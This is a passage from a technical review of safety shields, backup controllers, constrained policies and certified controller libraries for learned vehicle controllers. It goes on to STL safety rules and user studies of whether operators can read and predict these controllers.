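A shield lets the policy propose an action and intervenes only if that action would break the rule. Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s², with a stationary obstacle 42 metres ahead. Every 0.1 seconds, the shield calculates whether the car could carry out the proposed action and then still stop in time. With speed v, proposed acceleration a, time step t and braking rate b, the distance required is

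vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

| Proposed action | Distance covered in 0.1 s | Stopping distance afterwards | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.01 m | 40.80 m | 42.8 m | Blocked |
| Hold speed | 2.00 m | 40.00 m | 42.0 m | Allowed |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 1.99 m | 39.20 m | 41.2 m | Allowed |

After any allowed action, full braking would still stop the car in time. Full braking is therefore still safe at the next check, so the car can never reach a position with no safe action. A simpler check for collisions in the next 0.1 seconds would not guarantee this, because it would let the car come within 3 metres of the obstacle at 20 m/s.

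For more complicated rules, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield by treating safety as a game between the controller and its environment. The computation goes roughly as follows:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as dangerous.
2. Add every state from which the environment can force the system into a dangerous state, whatever the controller does.
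3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to add.
4. Allow an action only if all its possible results lie outside the dangerous set.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. After the inlet valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield prevents it from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Closing it could lower the level by 3 litres before it can reopen, so when the tank runs low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Both limits follow from the written rule and a simple model of the tank, so nobody had to work them out in advance. The shield does not depend on the learned policy's internal structure.

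The shield can act before or after the policy. A "preemptive" shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A "post-posed" shield checks the policy's choice and replaces it if necessary, so it also works with a policy that has already been trained. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy rank several actions so that the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one. They prove that both kinds interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation under the model.

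*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the method on drones that deliver packages in a simulated grid of streets and buildings. One test used a shield designed as if a second drone were trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never broke the safety rule, even in training. It also learned the task much faster than an unshielded drone, though the unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward.

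Absolute safety is sometimes impossible or too restrictive, so the second test included shields that allowed some risk. In each cell of the grid, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. A shield that allowed no risk of a crash within 20 steps sent the drone on a long detour around a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone. With these two shields, the drone learned faster and collected more reward than with the strict shield or none.

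A risk limit of this kind does not cap the total risk. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps, and a shortcut has an 8% chance of a crash while the alternative is safe. The shield allows the shortcut because the drone could take the safe option from then on. It allows the shortcut again at each later step for the same reason, so a drone that takes it four times has a 28% chance of crashing. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but point out that shields that track past risks tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

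### A backup controller for a spinning F-18

Run-time assurance is the broader practice of letting an untrusted controller operate under a monitor that can switch to a trusted one. A simple example is the automatic pull-up that guarantees ground clearance. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated F-18 that must recover from a spin.

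Their backup is a sliding-mode controller, which combines the tracking error e, its rate of change and its sum over time into one number:

s = ė + λ₁e + λ₂∫e dt

If s stays at zero, the error dies away. For example, if λ₁ is 2 and the last term is negligible, an error of 4 degrees shrinks at 8 degrees per second. The controller pushes s towards zero with enough force to overcome any disturbance up to a known size. This makes it robust, but the constant reversals near zero can make the control surfaces chatter. The full command is

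u = u_RL + ζ u_SMC

where u_RL comes from the learned policy and u_SMC from the backup. As long as the errors in angle of attack, sideslip and bank are all within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), ζ is 0 and the policy flies alone. If any error exceeds that limit, ζ becomes 1. The backup switches off again only at a smaller error, so it does not flicker on and off at the boundary. A filter also keeps the learned commands within limits on deflection and rate.

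In 1,000 simulated flights from random starting conditions, the aircraft's angle of attack mostly ended within half a degree of the 20-degree target. The backup clearly reduced a half-trained policy's overshoot and oscillation. In a separate spin test with a fully trained policy, the policy alone recovered fastest, the combination was almost as fast with smoother control movements, and the backup alone took 8 to 10 seconds longer. All results for the fully trained policy come from a single training run. Sayyed and Sinha point out that the policy flying alone had no filter, so the comparison cannot separate the filter's effect from the backup's.

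The stability proof covers less than the simulations might suggest. It requires

ζε > δ̄ + d̄

where ε is the constant part of the backup's push, δ̄ is the largest error the learned policy can introduce, and d̄ is the largest outside disturbance. When the policy flies alone, ζ is 0 and the condition cannot hold. Sayyed and Sinha argue that the policy's errors are small enough in that region, but they base this on observed flights. At most, then, the proof shows that the backup can bring the aircraft back once it has strayed. Even that assumes that the control surfaces can deliver the full correction, which may be untrue if the learned policy has already pushed one of them to its limit.

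### Policies that can output only permitted actions

Cutting off elevator commands at −25 and +10 degrees is the simplest way to limit a policy by construction. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, extend this to limits that depend on the state. A network proposes an unrestricted action, and a series of fixed transformations, one for each rule, squeezes it into the permitted range. In one dimension, a suitable transformation is

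a = L + (U − L)(tanh x + 1) / 2

where x is the network's raw output, and L and U are the lowest and highest permitted actions. In open space, with limits of −1 and 1, a raw output of 2 becomes a move of 0.96. If a wall is 0.2 ahead, U falls to 0.2 and the same output becomes a move of 0.18. An engineer can inspect the action after each step and see which rule changed it and by how much. The transformations are also reversible, so the training method can still compute how likely the policy was to choose each final action. Simply rejecting forbidden actions would bias the training.

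Rietz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a series of targets without hitting obstacles or letting its battery fall below 20%. As the battery ran low, the battery rule shifted the permitted moves towards the nearest charging station. They report that the agent respected its constraints throughout training and that the learning problem became easier.

The order of the transformations sets the priority of the rules, because the last one determines the final action. If two rules conflict, the agent obeys the more important one. But with transformations like the one above, the agent can break the less important rule even when the two are compatible. Suppose the battery rule requires a move of 0.5 to 1 towards the charger, and the wall rule then limits moves to between −1 and 0.8. The second transformation turns the range from 0.5 to 1 into 0.32 to 0.59, so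 some moves are too short for the battery rule, although any move from 0.5 to 0.8 would satisfy both.

The agent in this test could also stop instantly, because each action was a change of position. A car at 20 m/s cannot, so a rule for a real vehicle has to include its stopping distance, as the braking shield does.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, restrict the policy to a library of certified controllers. Each of the 81 controllers is a set of gains for a small quadcopter, and a network picks one every 0.1 seconds. All of them share a common Lyapunov function, the kind of error measure that makes switching harmless in any order:

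V(z) = zᵀPz

Here z lists 14 tracking errors, such as those in position, velocity and yaw, and P is a matrix that weights them. For each controller with closed-loop matrix Aᵢ, the team checked that

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q

for a positive matrix Q, which means that V keeps falling when the target is still. With a moving target, V can rise slightly but cannot cross a certain limit. If the quadcopter starts within that limit, it stays there whatever the network chooses, including the random choices it makes in training.

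The team tested this with 700 simulated flights that started at up to 90% of the limit. Each flight used a fixed controller, the trained network or random switching, and none crossed the limit. In ordinary flights, the network's average hover error was 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 for a fixed controller from the middle of the library. Both were safe every time, so learning improved only accuracy, by about 2 millimetres.

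The library resembles a gain schedule because an engineer can read the gains in use at any moment. The choice of gains is still opaque, since it comes from a network with two hidden layers of 256 units.

### The limits of behaviour and the choice within them

All these methods make the limits of a vehicle's behaviour predictable. An operator who trusts the braking shield knows that the car will not hit the obstacle. When the shield intervenes, the reason is also clear and completely faithful: the proposed action required 42.8 metres and only 42 were available. When it does not intervene, the only explanation is that the action was permitted.

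The choice within the limits can be very wide. If the obstacle is 110 metres ahead and the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the shield allows everything from full braking to full acceleration for the next two seconds. Afterwards, the car could be travelling at 10 to 24 m/s and have covered 30 to 44 metres. The operator would have to know the policy to narrow these ranges.

The range of allowed actions shrinks as the car approaches the obstacle. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when the obstacle is 40 metres away, full braking is the only action left, so anyone who knows the rule can predict it. The car's behaviour is therefore easiest to predict from the rule when the car is closest to breaking it. Stricter rules make behaviour predictable in more situations but reduce performance. The drone that could take no risk had to go around the building, so its route was easier to predict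 than that of a drone allowed to fly between the buildings, but it earned less reward.

### Wrong and incomplete rules

A shield enforces the rule as written, even if it differs from the intended rule. If the altitude formula has F where it should have G, it requires the aircraft to be above 500 feet at some point, not throughout. The flight that dips to 480 feet scores −20 on the intended rule and +120 on the mistaken one.

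Ye and Yin found that such mistakes are common when language models translate plain-language requirements into STL. They used 500 expert-written requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The best models translated about 89% correctly on the first attempt. One small model turned "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes" into a formula that required a blind to be closed only at some moment during those 5 minutes. Another of its formulas used 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes.

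To fix this, they translate each formula back into plain language and let the user correct it. With an automated judge in place of the user, this raised the accuracy of the four strongest models to between 98.0% and 99.2%. Experts then checked 634 formulas accepted by the full process and found five to be wrong. In sessions with real users, the same four models produced an accepted formula 92.5% to 100% of the time. The approach does not depend on whether people can read STL.

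However, it can only check a formula against what the user has in mind, and a rule that matches the user's intent can still leave out a hazard. The F-18 controller, for example, controls attitude but not airspeed or flight-path angle, which follow from the physics. The simulation starts at a nominal altitude of zero to make the height loss easy to read, and the aircraft sinks from there. If it levelled out perfectly at a height where a real aircraft would already have hit the ground, it would still meet every target.

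Incomplete rules are still easier to correct than an incomplete reward whose effects are encoded in a network's weights. A reviewer can look for missing rules, and an engineer can add one without retraining the policy, although the policy may then perform worse because it was trained without that rule.

### Describing a vehicle's failures in STL

One way to discover missing rules is to search for failures and describe those in STL too. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) did this for a simulated car that drove by written rules. The method treats the car as a black box, so it could also test a learned policy.

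The search starts with 1,000 random formulas about what other road users do, such as "the oncoming car accelerates hard for the first second". For each formula, the software simulates traffic that satisfies it and records how often the car crashes and how probable that traffic is. It keeps the best formulas, mutates and recombines them, and repeats this for 30 generations. The baseline makes unusual events more frequent.

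In one scenario, the car had time to turn left before an oncoming vehicle arrived. The search found the formula

G_[0,0.36](hard acceleration)

where the times are in seconds. When the oncoming vehicle behaved this way, 96.8% of the simulations ended in a collision, compared with 0.8% for the baseline. In a second scenario, the car should have waited, but the oncoming vehicle switched on its turn signal and then drove straight ahead. The car trusted the signal and turned, and 99.4% of the simulations ended in a collision. An engineer who reads this formula knows at once which assumption to question.

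Other formulas were less helpful. One allowed either a turn signal or hard braking in the first moments, and only 16.4% of the simulations that satisfied it ended in a collision, though this was still far above the baseline's 0.18%. At a crosswalk, a formula that produced a collision every time set the pedestrian's acceleration to exactly 0.019 and −0.026 m/s² in the two directions. This formula is short and easy to read, but it describes one way of walking and does not show which other pedestrians are in danger. Corso and Kochenderfer themselves judged how readable the formulas were.

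### When the vehicle differs from the model

The braking shield assumes that the car can slow down at 5 m/s². On a wet road where it manages only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The shield would still let it hold that speed until an obstacle was 40 metres away, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. If the brakes delivered the full 5 m/s² but responded a tenth of a second late, the car would hit it at about 4.5 m/s.

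Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into their method. Their safety game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. If the real environment departs from the model, the guarantee no longer applies. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for these cases, such as braking or landing. They add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, which matters here because the braking calculation starts only if the camera detects the obstacle.

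The quadcopter experiments tested such a guarantee outside its proof's assumptions, which are an exact model, no delay and motors that never reach their limits. With a 60-millisecond sensor delay, the certified library was still safe in every flight, but a second library of 81 controllers was safe in only 2% of flights. Each of those 81 controllers was stable alone, but the team found no common Lyapunov function for them. With a 100-millisecond delay, no controller was safe.

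The second library's wider range of gains may explain much of the difference at 60 milliseconds, because higher gains generally tolerate less delay. The result may therefore be weaker support for certification than it looks. Tsai and colleagues do not claim that their proof extends to delays.

Engineers can make the model more pessimistic. A shield that assumes braking at 4 m/s² would protect the car on the wet road but make it start braking at least 10 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one. Assumptions about other road users involve the same trade-off. If a shield assumed that turn signals are always accurate, it would permit the left turn that led to a collision in Corso and Kochenderfer's test. If it assumed that any oncoming driver might accelerate hard at any moment, the car would be safer but might wait a very long time to turn.

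### Sudden interventions and policies that rely on the shield

A shield that interferes as little as possible acts only at the last safe moment. For example, a car 42 metres from an obstacle is allowed to hold its speed, but a tenth of a second later, at 40 metres, it must brake as hard as it can. A safety driver could mistake the sudden braking for a fault and release the brakes, which would cause the collision that the shield was preventing.

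An earlier, gentler intervention would be easier to understand. But at 20 m/s, a shield that began to brake at 3 m/s² would have to start about 67 metres from the obstacle, so it would override the policy in many situations that are still safe. Another option is to leave the shield unchanged and display its margin, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. At the same speed, the margin is 20 metres when the obstacle is 60 metres away, 2 metres at 42, and zero at 40. The margin is the robustness score of the braking rule, so the controller already has the inputs to compute it. The driver could see from a falling margin that hard braking was near.

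A policy can also come to rely on its shield. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating towards an obstacle, and the shield brakes instead. If training credits the proposal with the good result of braking, it does not discourage the policy from proposing acceleration again. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, since the shield always turns the unsafe proposal into a safe action. They also describe a version that penalises unsafe proposals, but the penalty does not guarantee that the trained policy will avoid them, so both versions still need the shield after training.

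This is acceptable if engineers treat the policy and the shield as a single controller and never test, certify or fly one without the other. The shield must then be as reliable as any other safety-critical part. Engineers can also record how often the shield intervenes. A policy that needs correction once in a thousand flights relies on the shield far less than one that needs it every few seconds, even if neither has ever broken the rule.

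A saliency map or distilled tree of the network describes only the commands the network proposes, and the shield may replace some of these before the vehicle executes them. If the shield replaces 30% of the commands in some situation, a tree that copies the network perfectly mispredicts the vehicle's commands 30% of the time in that situation. To describe the vehicle's behaviour, engineers have to explain or distil the policy together with its shield.

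## Whether operators understand and predict these controllers better

Readable policies, named manoeuvres and written safety rules give an operator information about a learned controller, but few of the researchers who built them tested whether people could use that information. The usual argument has three steps: someone who can read a policy can work out its next action, someone who can work out the action can foresee what the vehicle will do, and someone who can foresee this will trust the vehicle when it deserves trust and take over when it does not. Each step can fail even if the previous one holds. Experiments with online volunteers, specialists in formal logic and air traffic controllers provide some evidence on each step, mostly from tasks much simpler than supervising a real vehicle.

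### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes two audiences for explanations. "Development and post-operations" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. It should help them connect the system's inputs to its outputs, find remaining bias and check for unintended behaviour. EASA mentions saliency maps only as an example of a possible method. Investigators also need a recording from which they can reconstruct the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs.

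"Operational" explainability is for the people who use the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. EASA asks for five attributes. To illustrate them, suppose an automated controller is about to make its aircraft descend to avoid another.

| Attribute | What EASA asks for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | A clear and unambiguous form | "Descending, traffic ahead" |
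| Relevance | Enough information to judge whether the action is appropriate | The other aircraft's distance and closing speed |
| Level of abstraction | Detail that suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise | A few words now, more in quiet cruise |
| Timeliness | An explanation when the user needs it | A warning before the nose drops |
| Validity | A valid explanation for each relevant output | The traffic really is the reason for the descent |

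EASA suggests ways to achieve the first four, but gives validity only one sentence and no method, even though validity is where heat maps, attention weights and the written reasons of driving models are weakest. A message could be clear, relevant and timely and still give the wrong reason for the descent.

EASA's guidance on timing is more detailed. If a system can lower the undercarriage, it should tell the crew before doing so, because the extra drag affects the aircraft's performance and a surprise could startle them. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation during an emergency when there is no time for one, so the explanation can come afterwards. Pilots can also learn in training how the system works and supply their own explanations in flight, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

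How much explanation users need during operation depends on how authority is divided between them and the AI. Current design rules are enough for an AI that only improves an existing display. A supervisor who can override an autonomous system needs enough information to do so, while a fully autonomous system has no user to inform. Engineers and investigators need explanations at every level of autonomy.

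EASA accepts that some explanations should reduce trust, such as a message that the system is malfunctioning. It lists explanations as only one influence on trust, alongside the user's experience, the system's reliability and the predictability of its decisions. A system can therefore be predictable without providing explanations.

These objectives are guidance, and EASA wrote them before it extended the framework to reinforcement learning. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of the next issue, which adds reinforcement learning and systems with more autonomy, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Separately, in November 2025, EASA proposed a rule in response to the EU's AI Act that would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, these specifications cover explainability, and a second proposal will connect them to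 existing aviation rules.

In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that explanations should be "fit for the safety and operational context". It warned that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. EASA regulates civil aviation, so its advice does not bind the military programmes that fly learned controllers on fighters.

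### Working out the next action

An online experiment with 231 people tested whether a readable policy helps people predict a car's actions. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) and *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) report the same number of participants and the same main statistics. They appear to describe one experiment, so the second paper does not count as a replication.

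Participants watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway. After a one-minute introduction, they saw four eight-second clips and chose the car's next actions from five options, rating their confidence each time. They then answered the same four questions with a description of the car's policy in front of them. Each person received one of four formats:

- a decision tree
- a text generated from that tree
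- a simplified and indented version of the text
- a program made of if-else statements

All four described the same policy, so the experiment compared formats rather than policies.

The main score measured how much each person improved:

score = Σ c₂δ₂ − Σ c₁δ₁

Here δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, c is the confidence rating from 0.2 to 1, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for before and after the description. Someone who gave a wrong answer with confidence 0.6, then the right one with confidence 0.8, would gain 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points. Someone who became more confident in a wrong answer would lose points.

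The tree worked best. According to the researchers' regression estimates, people with the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than those with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those with the original text. Compared with the simplified text, the improvement score was 2.5 points higher with the tree and 1.4 points higher with the program.

But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, and found the program the hardest to use. One called the program "functionally useless". Users may prefer text explanations even when these help them least. This matters because some recent driving models generate plain-language explanations that do not always match the trajectories they plan.

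The effect also depended on computing experience, which only 46 of the 231 participants reported having. Among people with little experience, the lead over the simplified text on the improvement score was about 2.2 points smaller for the tree and 1.4 points smaller for the program. If these estimates add to the main ones in the usual way, the tree's lead for inexperienced people would be about 0.4 points, and the program would have no lead. The finding that trees help people predict may therefore apply mainly to people who have written programs.

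Every participant received some description before the second round of questions, so the experiment can show that a tree is better than text, but not how much a tree helps compared with seeing the clips again.

### When the inputs have no names

A format can also be easy to follow without helping people understand the vehicle. In *ReShap*, which distils learned policies into trees and formulas, 50 people used a decision tree to work out an agent's action in four situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

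The tree's inputs were 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen. In the paper's worked example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 (6.81) is above its threshold of 0.81, while feature 7 (0) and feature 11 (11.71) are below their thresholds of 1.97 and 20.08. People can follow these steps by comparing decimals, without knowing where the ghosts are or what the agent would do if one came closer. Even perfect answers would therefore show only that people can trace a path through a diagram.

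The questions do not seem to match the published tree. The tree begins by testing feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. The study also had no comparison group with a different format.

The researchers acknowledge that the features lack meaning. A better candidate was the tree they also distilled for landing a simulated spacecraft, because its inputs are physical quantities. One of its paths fires the main engine if the craft is sinking faster than 0.1 and its rate of rotation is no higher than 0.02, in the simulator's units. A reader could predict from this that a faster descent will keep the engine on. A study could measure how much of the benefit comes from the input names by giving one group this tree and another group the same tree with the names removed.

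### Judging everything that a rule allows

Before approving a safety rule, a reviewer must judge all the behaviour it permits, which is harder than predicting one action from one situation. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on this judgement, using rules written in signal temporal logic. Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems.

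Participants saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid and a set of rules for the blue team's movements. The red agents never moved. To win, the blue team had to avoid them, reach the flag and bring it home. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that some permitted plans would lose. Each person judged 30 cases from a set of 60. Some rules appeared as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

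The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

People tended to approve the rules, so they were right more often than wrong when the rules were valid, and wrong more often than right when the rules permitted a losing plan. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped as soon as they found one winning plan. Suppose the rules require the blue agent to bring the flag home within 20 moves and to avoid the red agents for the first 10. A reader can easily imagine a safe route that obeys both rules, but to reject them, the reader has to look for a route that obeys them and still fails, such as one that runs into a red agent on move 15.

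Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve participants' accuracy, although they preferred the text. Unfamiliar notation was therefore not the only difficulty. This is a reason for caution about Ye and Yin's method of checking a formula by translating it back into plain language, because people may misjudge the translation too.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The experts were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A certifier therefore could not use a reviewer's confidence to decide which judgements to recheck.

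Siu and colleagues also searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

The experiment probably understates what trained reviewers could do with a system they know well. The game was new to everyone, and participants earned extra money for correct answers but faced no special penalty for approving a dangerous rule. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study of a related logic, they found that people did better at deciding whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula, but still had more trouble recognising sequences that violated the formula than sequences that satisfied it.

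A solver like the one that exposed the Pong tree's fault could do much of the work that people found hard by searching for a permitted plan that loses the flag game. The reviewer would then only have to judge whether that plan was acceptable. Siu and colleagues make a related recommendation, to show example plans alongside the rules.

### Air traffic controllers watching two agents

Professionals may not need to read a policy if they can watch it work on a problem they already understand. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing agents that suggest altitude or heading changes for aircraft. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while watching two of these agents manage simulated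 traffic.

Hawk follows rules and decides only the next instruction, while Falcon uses optimisation to plan routes for several aircraft together. Neither agent was a learned policy. For both agents, a display listed recent instructions and marked the "relevant aircraft", meaning the traffic that limits what a selected aircraft can safely do. For Falcon, it also showed the planned routes.

The display helped controllers find specific faults. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. The controllers considered this far too cautious. At that closing speed, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, so an aircraft 15 miles behind would take 50 minutes to reach the 5-mile minimum separation.

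Hawk was generally the easier agent to interpret, but its simplicity did not always help. It kept giving headings to an aircraft that the controllers would have returned to its own navigation, and they could not understand why. Hawk followed written rules, but the controllers saw only the relevant aircraft and the instructions, which did not explain this decision.

Falcon's display showed where the agent planned to send each aircraft, which is what an operator most needs to know to predict the aircraft's movements. Controllers saw the benefit, but they had to follow the plans for all the aircraft at once, and one said of the full set that "it is a lot to interpret".

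Air traffic controllers often judged that the agents fell short of professional standards. One said they became steadily more negative after an agent repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not earn a controller's trust. A good display should reduce trust in an agent that performs badly, so this distrust does not necessarily mean the display failed.

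These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, and their study had no comparison group without the displays. They also did not check the controllers' criticisms independently, for example by simulating both the agent's instruction and the one the controller would have given.

A learned agent would be harder to display in this way. Falcon identifies the relevant aircraft as part of its planning, so the display shows information it uses. A neural network does not usually identify them, so engineers would have to estimate which aircraft matter, for example by deleting one at a time and checking whether the agent's decision changes. That method can miss some that matter.

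### Trusting a controller only when it is right

Trust is well calibrated if an operator relies on the controller where it is reliable and takes over where it is not. A trust rating cannot measure this, because a high rating is desirable only if the controller is reliable. Tambwekar and Gombolay found that none of their four formats significantly changed people's trust ratings. They also showed some participants an introductory video in which the car crashed and others one in which it finished safely, with the same policy driving in both. The successful video improved people's attitude towards the system but did not significantly affect their trust or predictions.

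A better measure would count how often people take over when they should and when they should not. Suppose a controller makes a mistake in one situation out of 100, and a supervisor notices half of the mistakes but also interrupts 2% of the correct actions. In 10,000 situations, the supervisor would stop 50 mistakes and interrupt 198 correct actions. Whether this makes the vehicle safer depends on how much harm an unnecessary takeover does. If taking over always prevents the harm from a mistake, supervision helps when

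e × h × M > (1 − e) × f × U

Here e is the controller's error rate, h is the share of mistakes that the supervisor stops, and f is the share of correct actions that the supervisor interrupts. M is the harm from a mistake that nobody stops, and U is the harm from an unnecessary takeover. For a supervisor who stops half of the mistakes, the highest acceptable value of f is:

| Controller's error rate | If both kinds of error are equally harmful | If an unstopped mistake is 20 times as harmful |
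|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.1% |

The better the controller, the smaller the share of correct actions a supervisor can interrupt without making the system less safe. An explanation that makes people more suspicious in general would raise both the share of mistakes they interrupt (h) and the share of correct actions they interrupt (f), and could make a reliable vehicle less safe. One that makes them more comfortable in general would lower both. To be useful, an explanation has to help people distinguish mistakes from correct actions.

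Unnecessary takeovers can be very harmful, for example when a safety driver overrides a shield's emergency braking.

The flag-game experiment came closest to measuring both kinds of error, because it counted judgements of valid and invalid rules separately. Its participants approved too many dangerous rules, which corresponds to a low h. This suggests that a readable rule can falsely reassure people. However, no group judged the same behaviour without seeing the rules, so the experiment does not show that reading them made people more trusting.

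### Decisions in a few seconds

Participants in the highway experiment took an average of 18 minutes to make eight predictions and complete several questionnaires, but a safety pilot may have only a few seconds. If working through four comparisons in a tree takes four seconds, a policy that acts 50 times a second issues 200 more commands in that time, and an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 800 metres.

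Nobody can follow an inner-loop policy this way in flight, however readable it is. A pilot could study the policy beforehand, as EASA's idea of latent explainability implies. The highway experiment did not test this, because participants had the description in front of them while they made their predictions. In a direct test, people would study a tree and then, without looking at it, predict what the vehicle will do in the next few seconds, under a time limit. Tambwekar and Gombolay note that people's preferences might also change as they get used to a format.

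The alternative is to show very little during flight, such as the current manoeuvre or the distance remaining before a shield intervenes. EASA accepts that this involves a trade-off, since a long explanation takes too much attention in an emergency and a very short one may not help the user understand enough.

EASA's advice to inform the crew before an important action is also difficult to apply to some learned policies. A network that chooses a new elevator deflection 50 times a second has no plan to announce, but a hierarchical policy that holds each manoeuvre for several seconds can announce it before it begins. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent, which could change its sub-policy ten times a second, could not have given the pilot much warning.

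Engineers could instead predict the flight path by running the policy ahead in a simulator. If the simulation is fast enough, the display could show where the aircraft will be in five seconds, even if the policy is opaque. The prediction would be wrong if another aircraft turned unexpectedly or if the simulator differed from reality, but a pilot might still find a line on a map more useful than a readable tree. An experiment on readable policies should therefore include this kind of display as a comparison.

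### Online volunteers and trained operators

Explanations could be more or less useful to pilots and safety drivers than to online volunteers. These operators know how the vehicle normally behaves, they practise emergencies, and a mistake can kill them. Tambwekar and Gombolay recognise that their participants, who watched a simulated car, may not have felt the consequences of relying on it. People with more at stake might study a decision tree more carefully, but fear and workload could leave them less able to use it.

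The kind of expertise people have also matters. Computing experience made trees and programs more useful in the highway experiment, and familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy in the flag game, but a pilot may have neither. The air traffic controllers in Project Bluebird instead compared each decision with what a competent colleague would have done, which let them recognise poor decisions quickly without first learning how the agents worked.

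Professional standards may be less reliable for judging learned controllers, which sometimes behave in unusual but harmless ways. The interceptor drone's rudder swings, for example, might well have led a pilot to take over, although they barely affected its interception rate. An operator would have to learn which oddities are normal for that controller, and a list of them might be more useful in training than a general explanation of how the network works.

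Training can also teach people to look for failures. Siu and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from auditing, quality assurance and law, where people practise finding cases that break a rule. An equivalent exercise for pilots would use recorded flights, some with faults that engineers had inserted. Trainees would stop the recording when they thought the controller had made a mistake. Instructors could then measure how many faults the trainees caught, how many correct manoeuvres they interrupted and how long they took, with and without the readable policy.
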